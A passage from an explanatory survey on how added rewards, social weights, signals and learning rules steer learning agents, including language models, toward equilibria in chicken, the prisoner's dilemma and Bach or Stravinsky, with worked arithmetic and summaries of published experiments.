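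The models learned the intended strategies, and some carried over to four other two-player games. The deontological strategy carried over better than the utilitarian one. A rule about moves may be easier to apply in a new game than a comparison of total payoffs, because the comparison requires the model to read the new payoff table correctly. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that it is hard to tell how general the learning was, because the test games resembled the training game and training took many steps. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final move, not the reasoning that led to it.

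*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training agents by imitation instead of trial and error. The researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and a moral agent in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The moral agent, *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what it would get if everyone acted as it does, and it doesn't need to observe anyone else's payoff for that part of its reward. The researchers had to assume beliefs about how others play, and these assumptions replace the learning process that would otherwise select the equilibrium.

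Selfish agents can exploit fine-tuned models, as they can other prosocial agents. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found ethical constraints encourage language models to cooperate but may also make them easier to exploit. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a utilitarian agent cooperates even with a player that is certain to defect, whereas an agent that only has to avoid betraying cooperators can defect against that player.

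Tennant's *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists further limits of rewards written down in advance. These rewards take few resources to use, and anyone can check which values they contain, but they are simple and can't adapt to users with different preferences. Tennant proposes combining them with reward models learned from people, so that the written rewards provide a fixed foundation and the learned part adjusts to the user.

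## Chicken: when caring about the other removes the conflict or causes the crash

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that counts its partner's payoff as its own gives up a point whenever it cooperates with a defector. In chicken, even a selfish driver yields to one who is certain to go straight, because swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0. A modest social weight therefore mainly affects which driver yields. Both drivers yield if the weight is large enough, and neither does if it is negative enough.

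### Two thresholds for the social weight

An agent that adds w times its partner's payoff to its own gets these rewards in the chicken game from the first section:

| Agent's reward | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3 + 3w | 1 + 4w |
| **Straight** | 4 + w | 0 |

If the partner swerves, swerving is at least as good as going straight when 3 + 3w ≥ 4 + w, so when w ≥ 1/2. If the partner goes straight, swerving is better when 1 + 4w > 0, so when w > −1/4. (These thresholds and the other calculations for this table are plain arithmetic, not published findings.) For two agents with the same weight:

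- **Above 1/2:** both always swerve and get 3 each.
- **Between −1/4 and 1/2:** the game is still chicken, and in each pure equilibrium one driver yields.
- **Below −1/4:** both always go straight, and the crash is the only equilibrium.

If its partner swerves, an agent gains 1 point by going straight, but the partner loses 2. The agent no longer benefits from going straight once it gives its partner's points half the weight of its own. If the partner goes straight, swerving gains the agent 1 point and the partner 4, so a little spite is enough to make the agent prefer the crash.

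With relative reward (w = −1), yielding leaves the agent 3 points behind and crashing leaves it level, so two such agents always crash. The same happens in every symmetric game of chicken, because the agent that insists loses more from a crash than the agent that could have yielded. The upper threshold depends more on the payoffs. With those in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues (6, 2, 7 and 0), a weight of 1/4 is enough to make both agents swerve.

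The inequity penalties from the previous section can also cause a crash. With a = 1 for being behind and b = 0.5 for being ahead, a driver who yields gets 1 − 3 = −2, and one who goes straight against a swerver gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Each driver still gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. Mutual swerving is now an equilibrium, but so is the crash, because a driver who swerved alone would fall behind and get −2 instead of 0. A driver does better by swerving only if itiss more than 80% likely that the other will swerve too. If both drivers' starting beliefs are random, both go straight immediately and never change in 64% of cases, while both swerve immediately in only 4%.

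### Why spite tempts designers

Suppose one agent has a social weight and its partner is a plain learner. If the weight is above 1/2, the agent always swerves, so its partner learns to go straight and earns 4, while the agent gets 1. If the weight is below −1/4, the agent always goes straight, so its partner does best to swerve, which gives the spiteful agent a real reward of 4.

Spite helps here because it commits the agent to going straight. A selfish agent has a reason to swerve if its partner goes straight, but a spiteful agent doesn't, so its partner can avoid a crash only by swerving. A bonus of more than 1 point for going straight would create the same commitment without depending on the partner's payoff. Either commitment helps only if the partner adapts. Against a partner that never swerves, the committed agent crashes in every round, while a plain learner would swerve and get 1.

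Now suppose two designers each choose what kind of agent to build and care only about that agent's real reward. The table gives this reward for the row designer's agent, assuming that two plain learners are equally likely to reach either equilibrium.

| Row designer's agent | Against prosocial (w > 1/2) | Against plain | Against spiteful (w < −1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
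| **Plain** | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Spiteful** | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A designer who expects a plain opponent does best by building a spiteful agent. If both designers reason this way, both agents get 0. The designers could agree to build prosocial agents and get 3 each, but either could then gain a point by secretly building a plain one.

The designers also face a game of chicken, because the best reply to a spiteful agent is one that yields. If neither can see what the other is building, they may end up in the equilibrium where each builds a spiteful agent with probability 0.6 and a plain one otherwise. The agents then crash in 36% of pairings and average 1.6, well below the 2.5 that two plain learners would get.

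*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies a similar choice, in which designers choose how their agents learn instead of what rewards the agents receive. The agents could predict each other's moves and adjusted their strategies after every round. If both swerved, each received 30. If only one swerved, it received 0 and the other received 40. If they crashed, each lost 30. When both agents were plain learners, one learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve. Small differences in their random starting values determined which agent went straight.

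Hutter then used opponent-shaping agents. The designer set how large a learning step each agent assumed its partner would take. When an agent set to 3 played one set to 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the second 9.8. In some pairings the winner moved toward going straight regardless of what its partner did, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

A setting of 3 did well against every other setting, so both designers had reason to choose it, but two agents with that setting averaged only 21.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation also gave each player 30, two such agents averaged 29.8. Influence over a partner's learning helped both players in the prisoner's dilemma because each could use it to make cooperation worthwhile for the other, whereas in chicken each used it to make the other yield.

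Both agents ended up going straight when they used simpler approximations of the same learning methods with a high enough setting. Each learned as if going straight would make the other give way. Hutter's agents received no added rewards, so these results support the argument about commitment but don't test the thresholds for spite.

### How a small weight decides who yields

A weight between the two thresholds keeps both equilibria but changes how likely learners are to reach each one. Take the belief learners from the first section. An agent that thinks its partner will swerve with probability p is indifferent between its two actions when

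p = (1 + 4w) / (2 + 2w)

The learner goes straight if its belief that the other will swerve is above a threshold, and swerves if that belief is below it. The threshold is 0.5 for a plain learner, 0.8 at w = 1/4 and 1 at w = 1/2.

Suppose one agent has w = 1/4, its partner is a plain learner, and both start with random beliefs. The table gives the share of starting points that lead to each pair of opening moves.

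| Opening moves | Neither agent has a weight | One agent has w = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| That agent swerves, partner goes straight | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| That agent goes straight, partner swerves | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Both swerve | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both go straight | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If one driver swerves and the other goes straight, each move is the best response to the other, so neither driver changes. If both swerve, each driver's belief that the other will swerve rises until one belief crosses its threshold and that driver starts going straight. This is usually the partner, whose threshold is 0.5, while the threshold of the agent with the weight is 0.8. If both go straight, both beliefs fall, and the agent with the weight usually swerves first.

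When both agents learn at the same small rate, the agent that puts weight on its partner's reward ends up swerving from about 84% of starting points, compared with 50% without the weight. This weight is only half of what would make it swerve every time. The agent's average real reward falls from 2.5 to about 1.5, and its partner's rises to about 3.5.

If both agents have w = 1/4, they keep swerving for longer but eventually stop. If an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that its partner will swerve, and moves that belief a tenth of the way toward 1 each time the partner does, the belief passes 0.8 after nine rounds and the agent then goes straight.

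### A bonus for swerving

An individual bonus b for every swerve raises the agent's payoffs for swerving to 3 + b and 1 + b. If b is above 1, swerving is the best choice whatever the partner does. Smaller bonuses have the same effect as small weights. The agent is indifferent when it believes the partner will swerve with probability (1 + b)/2, so a bonus of 0.6 gives the same threshold of 0.8 as w = 1/4. A plain partner can also exploit the agent in the same way.

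Paying the bonus only when both drivers swerve doesn't protect the agent from a partner who goes straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a bonus for mutual cooperation could still defect against a defector. In chicken, the agent's best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, even without a bonus. A joint bonus above 1 makes swerving the best response to a driver who swerves as well. Swerving is then always the agent's best choice, and the partner can still go straight and get 4.

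Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten raises the threshold for the bonus to 10 but leaves the threshold for the social weight at 1/2. A designer who knows only the relative sizes of the payoffs may therefore find the weight easier to set, provided the agent can observe its partner's payoff.

Signals based only on an agent's own payoff can make the crash an equilibrium. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation in artificial systems* examines agents that prefer payoffs close to a target level. In its chicken game, an agent gets 4 for going straight when the other swerves, 3 when both swerve, 2 for swerving when the other goes straight, and 1 for a crash. An agent with a target between 1.5 and 3.5 prefers to swerve whatever the other does, because 3 is closer to its target than 4, and 2 is closer than 1. With a higher target, the agents still face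 a game of chicken, and one learns to exploit the other.

If both targets are below 1.5, the agents prefer a crash to yielding but also prefer mutual swerving to exploiting a swerver. Mutual swerving and mutual crashing are then both equilibria. As with the inequity penalties, which one the agents reach depends on how likely they are to swerve at the start.

### Mutual swerving without a change of incentives

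Some learners settle on mutual swerving even though it isn't an equilibrium of the single-round game. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates and extends a model that Macy and Flache published in 2002. Each agent has a fixed aspiration level, and it becomes more likely to repeat an action that earns more than that level and less likely to repeat one that earns less. The agent never estimates what its other action would have earned, so it can't detect that going straight would earn more.

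The agents can settle permanently only on an outcome that satisfies both. With an aspiration of 2 in the chicken table, mutual swerving is the only such outcome, because a driver who swerves alone gets just 1. The results Izquierdo and colleagues describe imply that the pair will eventually converge to mutual swerving with certainty. With an aspiration of 0.5, a payoff of 1 is enough, so the pair can also settle on either outcome in which only one driver swerves.

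Raising the aspiration from 0.5 to 2 is like subtracting 1.5 from every reward. This leaves every best response unchanged and would not affect a belief learner, but it changes which outcomes these learners can reach. Whether a shaping reward affects the outcome therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with an aspiration of 2 in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. With a learning rate of 0.5, almost all pairs were cooperating after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, most agents still had a probability of cooperating near 0.37 after more than two million rounds.

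Mistakes also disrupt mutual cooperation. In chicken with an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, suppose both drivers are almost certain to swerve and one goes straight by accident. That driver gets 4, so its probability of swerving drops to about 0.5. The other gets 1, and its probability drops to about 0.75. They then have a one in eight chance of crashing in the next round.

Agents that remember the last round can do better. If both play Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift), a driver who goes straight gains 1 point now but loses 3 in the next round, when both go straight and crash. So mutual swerving is stable at any discount factor γ above 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. With γ = 0.9, Babes and colleagues' method would give potentials of 30 after matching moves and 27 after a mismatch. These potentials would favour mutual swerving at the start of learning without changing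 the equilibria.

Pavlov can appear among learners without any shaping. In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) simulated learners that chose between whole strategies for a repeated game instead of single moves. In chicken, Pavlov and grim trigger were the most common strategies. Grim trigger is much riskier in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because after one mistake two grim-trigger players crash in every round, although either would do better to yield. Across the four games in the study, pairs that converged quickly tended to cooperate, and pairs that took very long tended not to.

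### Groups that learn who yields

In a larger group, learners can settle their conflicts by treating each opponent differently. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 groups of six agents with a standard learning algorithm and no added rewards. In each episode, the agents played one round of chicken in random pairs, and each agent saw only who its opponent was. Both agents got 0 if they both swerved and −10 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got −2 and the other got 5.

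In nearly every pair, one agent learned to go straight and the other to swerve. The hierarchies were largely arbitrary, and the 300 groups produced 248 different ones. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If independent coin tosses had decided which agent in each pair went straight, about 98% of hierarchies would have contained a cycle. What an agent learned from one opponent therefore probably affected how it treated others.

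Trained agents could pass their hierarchy on to new ones. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, a median of 80% of the relationships among the four newcomers matched those in the trained agents' original group, compared with 50% expected by chance. When a newcomer failed to yield, the trained agents punished it by going straight too, which led to a crash. A few agents with settled behaviour can therefore influence which equilibrium the others reach, without changing anyone's rewards.

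A social weight would work differently with these payoffs. The pair's total is 3 when one driver yields and 0 when both swerve, so two agents with w = 1 would have no reason to swerve together. An agent would need a weight of at least 2.5 to swerve when the other swerves. At w = 1, the agents would have no conflict of interest because neither would care who yields, but they would still have to coordinate to avoid choosing the same action.

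### A shared signal

In Rachum and colleagues' groups, each agent used its opponent's identity to decide whether to yield. The more often the researchers replaced that identity with a random number, the weaker the dominance relationships became. Using identity this way can prevent crashes, but the agents at the bottom of the hierarchy almost always have to yield. A signal such as a traffic light can spread the yielding more evenly.

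Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go straight, so stopping earns 1 instead of 0. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going straight earns 4 instead of 3. Each driver averages 2.5, and they never crash. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following their own signal as long as the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are independent of each other.

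Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, calculates how often a light can show red to both drivers, giving each 3, before a driver who sees red gains by going straight because the other has probably stopped too. For the payoffs in the chicken table, the limit is one third of the time. At that limit, a driver who sees red thinks there is an even chance that the other driver has red too. Stopping and going straight then both earn 2 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

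The two drivers then average 2.67 each, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. If both also had a small social weight of w = 1/4, the light could show red to both up to two thirds of the time, and they would average 2.83. Without the light, the same weight would only delay when one of them started to insist.

The light makes this outcome possible, but learners may not reach it. They may instead learn to ignore the light, with one always going straight and the other always swerving, or learn to swerve on green and go straight on red. A designer could give both agents a bonus of more than 1 for swerving on red. Each would then always swerve on red, and would learn to go straight on green if the other usually swerves.

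If only one agent has this bonus, it is exploited less than it would be with a bonus for every swerve. Suppose the light always shows red to one driver and green to the other, and the partner is a plain learner that can respond differently to each colour. The agent yields on red and gets 1. On green it has no bonus and plays ordinary chicken, so it averages 2.5 if either driver is equally likely to be the one who yields. Its overall average is 1.75, compared with 1 for an agent that always swerves.

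## Bach or Stravinsky: choosing between two unequal conventions

In chicken, a large enough social weight leads both drivers to the outcome with the highest total. In Bach or Stravinsky, two outcomes tie for the highest total. The friends get 3 and 2 if they meet at Bach and 2 and 3 if they meet at Stravinsky, so the total is 5 either way. Caring about the total therefore gives an agent a reason to meet its partner but doesn't help it choose between the concerts.

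### Which signals favour a concert

Row goes to Bach if it thinks column will go there with a probability above 0.4, and column goes to Bach if it thinks row will go there with a probability above 0.6. If their starting beliefs are random, the probability that both go to Bach immediately and keep going is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The probability that both go to Stravinsky immediately and keep going is also 0.24. In the other 0.52 of cases, they start at different concerts and keep missing each other until one agent's belief crosses its threshold.

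An agent with social weight w gets 3 + 2w from meeting at its own favourite and 2 + 3w from meeting at its partner's. The table compares this weight with two bonuses, and its last column assumes that both agents learn at the same small rate. The shares, like the other calculations for this game, are arithmetic rather than published findings.

| Added reward | Both start at Bach | Both start at Stravinsky | Start apart | End at Bach |
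|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 50% |
| w = 1 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| w = 1 for row only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Bonus of 1 for going to Bach, for both | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 88% |
| Bonus of 1 each if both go to Bach | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 71% |

When both agents have w = 1, each gets a shaped reward of 5 wherever they meet, so both thresholds are one half. They no longer disagree about where to meet, but they still have to coordinate, and they start with different choices almost as often as before. If only row is prosocial, play tilts toward Stravinsky, because row now values both meetings equally and gives up on Bach sooner. Row's average real reward falls only from 2.5 to about 2.4, whereas in chicken a weight of just 1/4 lowered an agent's reward by a full point. With weights above 1, the agents disagree again, because each prefers its partner's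 favourite.

Below w = −2/3, meeting at the partner's favourite is worth less than 0, which is what an agent gets for missing its partner. Two such agents always choose their own favourites and never meet. A penalty of more than 2 for each point of being behind has the same effect, because an agent that joins its partner ends up one point behind, and the penalty more than cancels the 2 points it earned. Smaller penalties also make agents more likely to choose their own favourite. With the inequity penalties used earlier (1 for being behind and 0.5 for being ahead), both agents start at their own favourite from 51% of starting points, compared with 36% without the penalties.

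As in chicken, a spiteful agent does well against a plain learner, because the learner eventually joins it and the spiteful agent gets a payoff of 3. But designers have less incentive to build a spiteful agent here. If two designers each choose between a plain and a spiteful agent without seeing the other's choice, in the mixed equilibrium each builds a spiteful one with probability 0.2. Only 4% of pairs then never meet, compared with 36% that crash in chicken.

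The bonus for going to Bach works because it is tied to a particular concert. Row now gets 4 for Bach if column is there and 1 if not, so its threshold drops to 0.2, and column's drops to 0.4. The joint bonus gives nothing to an agent that is at Bach alone, so it is a weaker incentive to go first. An individual bonus above 2 makes row go to Bach whatever column does, which no joint bonus can do, and Stravinsky is then no longer an equilibrium. A bonus above 2 that row gets only when it is at Bach alone would have the same effect, and it would no longer be given once column joined.

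The results so far assume that someone has picked Bach for both agents. If each designer instead gives their agent a bonus of 1 for its favourite, 64% of starting points lead to both agents choosing their own favourites.

### Leading with a stubborn Q-table

An agent can also lead without any change to its rewards if its starting values favour one action. Suppose both agents are Q-learners with a single state and γ = 0, so each moves its estimate for an action toward the reward it just received. Row starts with an estimate of 3 for Bach and 0 for Stravinsky. Column is a plain learner that starts at 0 for both and picks at random when they are tied. Neither agent explores.

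Row goes to Bach. Whenever column goes to Stravinsky, it gets nothing, its estimates stay at 0, and it picks at random again. The first time it goes to Bach, it gets 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for Bach rises to 0.2, and it goes there from then on. Column takes two rounds on average to reach Bach, and row's estimate drops by only 10% each round they choose differently.

Babes and colleagues tried to guide learners this way in experiments on chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, which apparently succeeded but were not reported. Because this game has a single state, a potential would raise both of the row player's entries equally, so the designer has to set the two starting values separately.

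The outcome is less certain if both agents are stubborn. Suppose each starts with an estimate of 3 for its own favourite and 1.5 for the other concert. They go to different concerts and get nothing, so each agent's estimate for its favourite shrinks toward 0, halving in about 7 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 69 at 0.01. If column has the higher rate, it switches to Bach after seven rounds, while row's estimate for Bach is still 2.8. Column gets 2 there and stays, so the faster learner again ends up with the smaller share.

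This gives both designers a reason to make their agents learn slowly. If both use a rate of 0.01, the agents go to different concerts for at least 69 rounds and get nothing. Equal rates also make both agents switch in the same round, so they miss each other again and then switch back. Without exploration or some other source of randomness, they would never meet.

### Taking turns

The friends could also alternate between the concerts. Their total would still be 5 per round, but each would average 2.5. With γ = 0.9, going to Bach forever is worth 30 to row and 20 to column. Alternating, starting with Bach, is worth 25.3 to row and 24.7 to column.

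An agent with a single state can't learn to take turns, because it goes to whichever concert it rates higher. It needs to remember at least the last round, so that it can follow a rule such as going to Stravinsky after the two agents meet at Bach, and to Bach after they meet at Stravinsky or miss each other. If both follow the rule, an agent that breaks it once loses 2 or 3 points in that round and can regain at most about half a point by changing whose turn comes next. Turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, though not of a single round, as *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) notes.

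Memory makes turn-taking possible, but plain learners may well not find it. Once they have settled on Bach, an agent that tries Stravinsky alone gets nothing, so both have to try it in the same round. With ε = 0.1, both do so by chance in about one round in 400, and they would still have to learn when to switch back to Bach.

Shaping could help, but a bonus based only on an agent's own choices can fail badly. Suppose each agent gets a large bonus for switching concerts each time. If the two start at different concerts, both switch every round and never meet. One fix is to make the bonus depend on what both agents did, for example by rewarding a switch only after they have met. Another is to use a shared calendar as the agents' state and give a bonus for Bach on odd days and for Stravinsky on even days.

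Humans often take turns in games like this. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone on a related game in which two players compete for the better of two rewards and get nothing if both choose the same one. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could see each other moving toward a reward before either had committed.

### Which convention a group adopts

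In a larger group, the number of agents on each side also matters. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained 24 agents in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. In the standard version, an agent got a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could recolour unripe berries, and berries ripened faster when more plants shared their colour. All agents therefore did best in a field of a single colour, but they preferred different colours. With two colours and two groups, the choice has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky.

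Once a convention existed, it was very stable, so the field's starting colour mattered more than the agents' preferences. When the field started out entirely yellow, agents divided among four favourite colours left it alone. Even when all 24 preferred red, they made no serious attempt to replant it.

When the colours started out evenly mixed, agents had to build a convention, and two problems made this harder. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so even a group with identical tastes stopped planting once about 58% of the field was one colour. With four equal groups, agents also undid each other's planting and used a beam to temporarily remove each other from the game. These agents ate less than those in any other condition.

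Köster and colleagues then varied what might tip the balance:

- **Numbers:** in groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the largest group's colour spread, and agents in two of the smaller groups eventually planted it too.
- **Strength of taste:** a group of 8 could win against a group of 16 if its favourite berry gave it a high enough reward.
- **Visibility:** among four equal groups, the colour that the researchers made brighter won.

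The payoff table shows a parallel to the second result. If column gets 6 instead of 3 for meeting at Stravinsky, its threshold for Bach rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Both players then begin by choosing Stravinsky at 30% of starting points and Bach at 15%. Strong tastes didn't always help, however. In six runs, groups with uniform tastes generally did better than groups with varied ones, although Köster and colleagues had expected a few especially keen agents to act as pioneers for their group.

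These agents received no shaping rewards, so the study doesn't directly test a bonus added by a designer. But a stronger taste for one convention works like an individual bonus, and the results suggest that a large enough bonus can outweigh the number of agents who prefer the other convention. They also suggest that the bonus should be added early. The agents gradually changed conventions over long training, but failed to learn to switch from one episode to the next when the mix of tastes changed.

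### When agents learn different ideas of fairness

In the standard game, the obvious compromise is for the friends to toss a coin they can both see, then go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, so that each expects 2.5. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that every impartial way of weighing the players' interests leads to this solution. They therefore studied a version with no agreed answer, in which the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 1 at Bach, and both get 2 at Stravinsky.

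Each choice is best by a different reasonable standard. Bach now has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for whoever gets less. A coin toss between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, the highest product of payoffs.

The choice of social reward can therefore determine which convention the agents learn, even if no one specifies a concert. Two agents with w = 1 get 5 at Bach and 4 at Stravinsky, so they tend to choose Bach. With the inequity penalties from earlier, column gets 1 − 3 = −2 at Bach, so it always goes to Stravinsky, and row learns to join it.

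Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when different people train agents separately and the agents meet only afterwards. They trained some agents with LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, and others with a form of tit for tat that cooperates according to a given standard of fairness and punishes departures from it.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so. In the asymmetric concert game, separately trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but separate training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

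As a remedy, the researchers gave an agent a list of acceptable standards. When it detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its list. Pairs then failed only if their lists had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts either concert ends up at its partner's choice if the partner accepts only one. It is in the same position as a plain learner facing a spiteful one, and its designer has the same reason to make it less flexible.

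These agents had access to each other's rewards, which makes it easier to distinguish a partner with different standards from a selfish one. In practice, designers may have reasons to hide or misstate their agents' rewards.

### Language models that insist on their favourite

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between two options. Matching on one option gave GPT-4 10 points and the program 7, matching on the other reversed those scores, and failing to match gave both nothing. GPT-4 chose the option that favoured it every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It scored 50 points, but could have scored 85 by taking turns.

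Rewording the game made no difference, and changing the payoffs only changed which option GPT-4 kept choosing. GPT-4 had still picked up the pattern. When the researchers also asked it to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onward, or from the third when it only observed the same game between two other players.

When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to predict its partner's move and reason from that prediction before choosing, it began taking turns from the fifth round. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4, either with or without this prompt. With the prompt, people and the model chose the same option more often, and the people scored higher. Because the prompt changes how the model uses information and not what it is rewarded for, this result shows that better coordination doesn't always require a new reward.

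The models in this study (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2) are now old, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites GPT-4's behaviour when discussing this game. Somewhat newer models varied widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated play, GPT-4o agents moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents hardly at all. Letting agents talk doesn't reliably help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without communication.

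Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 38 games included Bach or Stravinsky with the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, and one of the opponents was an alternating partner. Averaged across six coordination games, the models' choices matched their partner's in 62% to 85% of rounds. We can't tell from this average whether newer models take turns, because it includes games such as the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome, and matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ. The evidence is also limited for the strongest models, which played each game only once against each fixed opponent.

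### Who should choose?

Babes and colleagues describe a teacher that guides its partner to "a specific beneficial equilibrium point". The choice of equilibrium is clear in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky each of the two equilibria favors a different player. Whoever designs the teacher therefore also decides which player gets 3 and which gets 2.

One defence of letting a designer decide is that, under either convention, even the friend who always gets the worse concert does better than in the mixed equilibrium. If the agents would otherwise take a long time to coordinate, both may gain from an arbitrary choice made early. This argument is strongest when the designer has no stake in the result, or when the same pair will play many games and can expect the advantages to even out.

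It is weaker when the designer works for one of the players. A bonus for Bach then looks like help with coordination, but it also gives the row player the larger share. Leaving the choice to the learners isn't neutral either. In the examples above, the slower learner, the more stubborn agent or the larger group prevailed, and in Köster and colleagues' field, a brighter colour was enough to decide the outcome. None of these advantages gives the losing side a good reason to accept the result.

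Flipping a coin or taking turns favours no one in the symmetric game, provided that the agents share a signal or remember enough. In the asymmetric game, people have to agree on a standard first, and some standards are easy to manipulate. If a mediator picks the concert with the higher total, row can claim payoffs ten times as large. The totals in the original game then become 32 for Bach and 23 for Stravinsky, and row gets its favourite. Multiplying the players' payoffs together avoids this problem, because exaggerating one player's payoffs by a constant factor changes every product by the same factor. The players must still be honest about how much they prefer one concert to the other.

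## How large the signal must be, how long it must last and who pays

How long a signal must last depends on whether it moves learners to an equilibrium the game already has or holds them at an outcome that isn't one. Moving them may take a few rounds. For example, a bonus that brings two friends together at the Bach concert can stop once each expects the other to be there, because both then want to go anyway. But a bonus that keeps two drivers swerving has to continue for as long as the designer wants that outcome, because without it each would gain by going straight. If the rewards are real money, somebody has to keep paying them.

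### When the signal can stop

Take the belief learners that settled on Stravinsky because column began with a belief of only 0.2 that row would go to Bach. Suppose a designer now offers column a bonus of 3 whenever it is at Bach alone. Bach is then at least as good for column as Stravinsky whatever row does, so column goes there in the first round and meets row. (This example and the later ones that use the payoff tables from the first section are arithmetic, not published findings.)

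If the designer withdraws the offer after two rounds, column goes back to Stravinsky for five rounds. Row keeps playing Bach during those rounds, so column's belief that row will play Bach keeps rising, and column returns to Bach permanently before row switches away from it. If the designer waits seven rounds before withdrawing the offer, column stays at Bach throughout. The offer costs nothing in either case, because column never plays Bach alone.

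In chicken, stopping the signal can do more harm than just removing its benefit. Suppose a bonus has kept both drivers swerving, so that the first now believes with probability 0.99 that the second will swerve, and the second believes with probability 0.9 that the first will. When the bonus ends, both go straight and crash six times before the less confident driver starts to swerve. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the next round, whatever they believe.

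Agents that remember the last round could keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma after the signal ends if they had learned the Pavlov strategy. But agents that get a bonus for every act of cooperation learn to cooperate whatever their partner does, so once the bonus ends, nothing deters defection. Agents trained with Baker's random social weights did better because they learned to treat defectors differently.

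### Measuring the temptation

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how large a signal must be to make the best outcome an equilibrium. It adds λ times the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is a pure equilibrium.

If a game has one best outcome, each profitable deviation from it raises the deviating player's payoff and lowers the total payoff. The selfishness level is the largest ratio of the player's gain to the loss in total payoff among these deviations.

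- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, and the total falls from 6 to 4. The level is 1/2.
- **Chicken:** a driver who goes straight against a swerver gains 1, and the total falls from 6 to 5. The level is 1.
- **Bach or Stravinsky:** both meetings have the highest total, and neither friend gains by leaving. The level is 0.

An agent gains 1 point by abandoning cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but doing so lowers the total less in chicken, so the total needs more weight in the agent's reward to remove the incentive. In matching pennies the level is infinite, because the game has no pure equilibrium and the total is always zero, so adding a multiple of it to the rewards can't create one.

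The total includes the player's own payoff, so λ corresponds to a social weight of w = λ/(1 + λ). That gives 1/3 for the prisoner's dilemma and 1/2 for chicken, which matches the earlier threshold for mutual swerving. Apt and Schäfer also prove that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the level.

Learners can still do badly without help in a game with a level of 0, because a level of 0 means only that some equilibrium has the highest total. In the stag hunt, which also has a level of 0, learners often end up foraging. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object to the measure for this reason, and because players may avoid their part of a good equilibrium if they expect others to deviate. They also point out that it doesn't account for where the extra reward comes from.

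### Rewards that players hand each other

If one designer trains all the agents, the extra reward is a number in a program, and nobody gives up anything to provide it. Independent players must provide it from their own rewards. Willis and colleagues let them sign a binding contract before the game, under which each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The aim is to find the largest s at which cooperating is at least as good for each player as defecting, whatever the others do.

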